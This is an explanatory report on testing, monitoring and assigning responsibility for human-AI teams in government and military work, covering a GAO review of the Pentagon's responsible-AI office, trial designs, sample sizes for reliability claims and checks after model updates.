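Elish's idea can also be taken too far. If everyone shares responsibility, each person may feel only slightly responsible. A reviewer who had plenty of time and ignored a clear warning shouldn't be able to shift the blame to the software. The column offers airline pilots as a partial counterexample, because they have worked with automation for decades. Airlines teach them how it fails and encourage them to fly by hand sometimes, so they can reasonably answer for more than a clerk who has had neither the training nor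 the time.

A fairer approach is to hold each person responsible for what they could control, and to put those responsibilities in writing before the system goes into use.

| Decision | Who should answer for it | What to keep on file |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral threshold | Head of the office | The calculation and the number of errors expected |
| Minutes per review | Head of the office | How many wrong verdicts reviewers catch at that pace |
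| Stated confidence and its validated range | Developer | Test results for each version |
| Currency of the source records | Owner of the database | Date of the last check |
| Verdict on a case the agent passes on | Reviewer | Her own estimate, recorded before she sees the agent's |

The head of the office has to sign for both the threshold and the expected errors. An official who must sign a forecast of 38 wrong verdicts a day, or 76 if the agent is overconfident, has a strong reason to find out which number is right. The reviewer also needs protection, so the office shouldn't make her justify only her rejections, as the Home Office did with its immigration tool.

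### The Pentagon's staff for responsible AI

Someone also has to check that offices do these things. In the Pentagon, much of that work falls to the Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the division in a report of 14 October 2026. The division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

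The department has more than 300 AI projects in development. If the three staff did nothing but review them, each project would get a little over two working days a year. They also have other duties, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Officials gave that work as one reason the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

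The GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools to identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI. However, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, an office could not tell if an agent's reliability had fallen from 95% to 90%.

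Six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use. A team that looks for risks should find some, so this is not a strong cause for alarm, and the other four teams may not have looked hard enough. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also too few to show how common any of these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that they come from a memo and not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 is more binding, but it excludes software that isn't part of a weapon, so the memo may be the only policy covering much of the military's analysis and planning software.

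The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO also wants Congress to consider ordering action on two older recommendations, one of them about identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The GAO's record of its earlier workforce recommendations shows that the Pentagon had promised to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work.

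## Testing the team before and during use

With so few central staff to review projects, an office will have to do most of its own testing. Testers usually examine the software by itself. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the equipment's performance and reliability and neglected how operators work with it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

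Testing the agent alone can't show how the team will perform, because that also depends on which of the agent's verdicts people accept. The National Academies committee notes that adding up the members' individual performances doesn't give the team's performance. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, cites cases in which teams did worse with an AI teammate than with people only.

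### A trial with three arms

The office should compare people alone, the agent alone, and the two together on the same cases. Suppose it has ten analysts and 500 past ships with known outcomes. The agent judges all 500 by itself. No analyst should see a ship twice, because she might remember it, so the office splits the ships and the analysts in half. One group of analysts judges one half of the ships alone and the other half with the agent, and the other group does the reverse. Every ship then gets a verdict under all three conditions. The analysts in each group divide the ships equally, so each analyst judges 100, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes a ship. Half of each group should start with the agent, so that practice and tiredness affect both ways of working equally.

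Test deadlines should match those of real work and include the time an analyst spends waiting for the agent and reading its output. The analysts should also get the kind of cases they normally handle, which the people in the DASH experiments did not.

The ships must be new to the agent as well. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled military systems, requires testers to hold back a set of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases that developers never see. An agent that can search could find a news report about the ship's seizure, so the office should block every record dated after the original decision. Preferably, it should also use ships whose outcomes became known after the developer trained the model.

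Using the same ships in every arm reduces the number needed. Suppose the agent is right on 80% of ships and the team on 85%, because the team corrects the agent on 10% and wrongly overrules it on 5%. The office would then need about 470 ships for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With different ships in each arm, it would need about 900 per arm. Both figures hold only if the verdicts are independent. Verdicts from only ten people aren't fully independent, so twenty analysts judging 50 ships each would be better than ten judging 100.

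The three arms show whether the team beats its better member, but not whether the agent's confidence figures helped. Testing that requires a fourth arm in which analysts see the agent's verdicts without the figures. Before the trial, the office should also write down what result would count as a pass. A team that only equals the agent might still be worth having if the law requires a person to decide.

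### What to record

For every verdict, the office should record who made it, how long it took, the stated confidence and whether it was right. It can then calculate accuracy, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity for the agent, the analysts and the team. Sensitivity is harder to measure in an accurate agent, because there are fewer errors to compare with its correct verdicts. With 100 errors in 500 verdicts, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, but with ten errors the margin is well over 0.1.

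The office also needs to know how people respond to advice. In this invented example, analysts judge first and then see the agent's verdict:

| Verdicts before advice | Ships | Team's final verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 280 | 280 |
| Only the agent right | 120 | 75 |
| Only the analyst right | 70 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

The team was right on 80% of ships, the same as the agent alone, because the analysts corrected the agent on 45 ships and wrongly rejected its advice on 45 others. Of the 70 ships that the analysts had judged correctly and the agent had misjudged, they accepted the agent's wrong advice on 25 (36%). Of the 120 ships that they had misjudged and the agent had judged correctly, they rejected its right advice on 45 (38%). If they had rejected right advice half as often, the team would have been right on about 84% of ships. This office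 should therefore teach its analysts when to accept the agent's advice, a need that the overall score does not show.

If analysts will see the agent's verdict before forming their own in real work, they should also see it first in the trial, because people use advice differently when they have already made a judgment. The office can then compare the analysts' final verdicts with those that colleagues reached alone on the same ships, though this comparison is less exact.

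An agent that is right 95% of the time would give wrong advice on only 25 of 500 ships. The office could plant extra errors, as researchers did in the experiments with misleading agents, but too many would lead analysts to distrust a good agent. The office should use planted errors to study people's reactions and leave them out when it calculates the team's accuracy.

### How many cases a claim needs

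Suppose a supplier claims that its agent is right at least 95% of the time when it is highly confident. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time has a 0.95ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error. For 59 cases that chance is 4.8%. If the agent makes no errors in 59 highly confident verdicts, the office can therefore accept the claim at 95% statistical confidence. (This second 95% describes how often such a test would expose an agent that only just fell short of the claim.)

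| Claim | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% right | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% right | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% right | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only highly confident verdicts count, so if the agent is highly confident about one ship in five, the office needs 295 ships to get 59 such verdicts. The cases also have to be independent. The office might learn little more from 59 of one company's ships with the same paperwork than it would from one ship.

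Good agents often fail the smallest test. An agent that is right 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of completing 59 cases without an error. With 336 cases, the office can allow up to ten errors and still support the 95% claim, and the same agent would pass about 92% of the time. The office must choose the number of cases beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until the agent passes, a poor agent will have more chances to pass by luck.

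### Attack warnings and simulation

Rare events don't happen often enough to supply these numbers. Even if Patriot had correctly classified all nine ballistic missiles it faced in 2003, that record would support only a claim that it recognizes at least 72% of such missiles. If an event happens twice a year, collecting 59 cases takes almost 30 years, and by then the equipment and the enemy will have changed. There has never been a nuclear missile attack on which to test a warning system.

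Harmless events are much more common than attacks, so an office can measure false alarms on real data. It could run a warning agent on several years of recorded radar tracks and count how often the agent reports an attack that never came. The 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 would have been enough to reveal a misclassification rate of one in a few thousand.

Testers need simulation for the attacks themselves. The Department of Defense requires test plans to include it for "infrequent and dangerous conditions" and for human-machine teaming. Testers can combine live exercises with virtual ones, in which people operate simulated equipment, and constructive ones, in which the forces are simulated too. Kim and Hutto (2025), of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, argue for building human-AI teaming into such simulations. A crew could face hundreds of simulated attacks, with broken sensors and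 one minute to decide, without endangering anyone. Testers could measure how often the crew follows wrong warnings or ignores correct ones.

A run of 299 correct warnings in a simulator supports a claim of 99% reliability only in that simulator. Its designers decide what an attack looks like, and a real enemy may do something they did not imagine. The crew also knows that nobody will die in the simulator, so they may act differently in a real attack.

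The chance that a warning is real depends on how common attacks are, as with the Army's network alerts, so simulation doesn't show this either. If half the simulated events are attacks, an agent that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events is right in 99% of its warnings. If only one event in 1,000 is an attack, about 9% of its warnings are right. Crews who practise on the first mixture will learn to trust warnings far too much, so some exercises should consist almost entirely of harmless events. To calculate the agent's stated confidence, an office should combine the detection and false-alarm rates from its tests with an openly stated assumption about how common attacks are.

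### What the Pentagon asks testers to check

The manual lists eight aspects of human-machine teamwork that testers must consider. They include how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour. Every test plan must also contain a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team.

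One item on the list, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", refers to people's trust in the system. None of the eight items requires testers to check whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so an office that wants this checked should add it to the plan.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so an agent built on a language model falls outside the Pentagon's most directly relevant test rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, recommends testing human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" early, but it also leaves generative AI to later editions. An office can still follow both documents voluntarily, because a three-arm trial does not depend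 on how the agent works.

Better guidance may take time. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that its models and measures for human-autonomy teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has a working group on a test standard, but its *Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation (HAISTE)* describes work still at the outline stage. The National Academies committee found little guidance on testing teams at the limits of what the AI system can do, where people most need to know that it may be wrong.

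### How Army Cyber Command qualifies its agents

Army Cyber Command treats its agents somewhat like new staff. Each agent has a work role, such as host analyst, and a "job qualification record", which for people lists the tasks a trainee must perform to a supervisor's satisfaction. Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that the agent trains for the role and then goes on a mission while a person watches, and that its supervisors correct and retrain it when it makes a mistake. He said the agents train "to the same standard" as people, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). The task force of eight to ten people created and trained its agents in about 45 days.

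Besides the daily checks by people, a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task without supervision, according to Ceder of Military Times. The procedure's strengths are that it approves an agent for a particular job and gives it more freedom only after people have watched it work. But the command has not published how many cases an agent must pass, how many errors it may make or whether anyone scores its confidence, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard is.

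A standard designed for people may also be too easy for an agent. An analyst who correctly investigates ten intrusions has probably learned a skill she can apply to an eleventh. An agent with the same record may fail on the eleventh because of a small difference in the input. The Department of Defense gives this sensitivity as one reason why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The agent should therefore be tested on many more cases than a trainee would be, including slightly altered versions of cases it has already passed.

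Daily checks can miss errors too. If 2% of an agent's outputs are wrong and a supervisor carefully checks 20 random ones a day, she has a 33% chance of seeing at least one error that day and an 87% chance over five days. Checking every output would take much longer. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an officer six months. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a person would need more than twelve working days to check what the agent produced in two.

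### Watching the team at work

Once the team is in use, the office should log the type of case, the agent's version and stated confidence, the analyst's own estimate and the final decision, and add the outcome once known. The office will learn most outcomes from ships it boards, so it should also arrange port inspections for a small random sample of the ships it clears.

The office can use the log to check whether the agent is still right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Suppose the office examines these verdicts in batches of 100 and raises an alarm when a batch has 17 or more errors. If the agent is still right 90% of the time, about one batch in 50 will set off the alarm by chance. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, about four batches in five will set it off. If accuracy has fallen only to 85%, about one batch in three will, so the office should also look at the total over several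 batches. It should run these checks separately for each route and type of ship, so that it notices a decline like the earlier one on disguised ships.

While the office waits for outcomes, which may take months, it can track how often the agent states a confidence of 90% or more, how often the analysts disagree with it and how many cases look unlike those in its records. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to review a sample by hand, though it doesn't prove that the agent has become worse. Analysts may change too. One who rejected a third of the agent's wrong verdicts in the trial may reject hardly any after six months of good advice. The office can occasionally give her a past case in which the agent was wrong, provided that it tells her it was a test before anyone acts on her verdict.

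The Department of Defense requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes that call for more testing. It also requires test organizations to make it possible to detect changes in the data promptly. Its examples of safeguards include automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version.

### After a model update

A more accurate agent can make the team worse. Suppose the old version of an agent states 90% confidence on half the ships and is right on 90% of those. It passes the other half, where it is right only 70% of the time, to an analyst who gets 80% right. The old version alone would be right on 80% of all ships, and the team is right on 85%. The new version is right on 84% but is overconfident. It states 90% confidence on every ship, so nothing goes to the analyst and the team's accuracy falls to 84%.

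Updates can also make what people have learned about an agent out of date. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates that made an AI system more accurate could still lower team performance, because the system no longer behaved as users expected. An analyst who has learned to double-check the agent on tankers will waste her effort if the new version makes its mistakes on container ships.

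The office should therefore treat a new version as untested. It can run both versions on the same held-back cases, examine the cases where they differ, and recount how often the new version is right at each level of confidence. To keep a 95% claim, the office needs another 59 highly confident verdicts from the new version, all correct, or one of the larger tests. A short trial with analysts should follow, because the comparison can't show how they will react. The old version should stay in use until the new one passes.

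This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, since few ships judged in that month will have known outcomes. The office will have to rely on archived cases and should keep adding recent ones so that the archive stays current. Retraining counts as an update too. When Army Cyber Command corrects an agent's mistake, the correction may change the agent's behaviour on tasks it has already passed, so supervisors should repeat those tests.

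Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling its users. A developer can catch this by running the same 50 archived cases every morning and checking whether the agent's verdicts and confidence figures change by more than their normal daily variation.

### How much evidence comes from real work

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of human-AI teams took place in laboratories and how many in real workplaces. The review by Kargarnovin and colleagues covers experiments published between 2015 and 2025 but sorts them only by subject. The largest group, 22%, belongs to no particular industry. Gaming and entertainment account for 19%, aviation, military and defence for 12%, emergency response for 11% and healthcare for 9%.

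These labels describe what a study was about, not where it took place. A study in which students fly a simulated drone in a university laboratory can be labelled "military". Several of the military, rescue and medical studies the review describes were simulations, so the 12% does not measure evidence from military operations. Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift towards applied, higher-stakes settings since 2020, but they base this partly on publication keywords, which are a more reliable guide to research topics than to test settings. They also did not grade the quality of the studies.

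There is even less evidence on confidence signals. Performance was the main subject of 24 studies and trust of 15, but the review lists confidence or self-confidence as a subject of only two, although others measured it. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for field studies that follow teams over time. Offices that log confidence and outcomes will already have much of the data for these studies, and they could publish the counts without revealing the cases.
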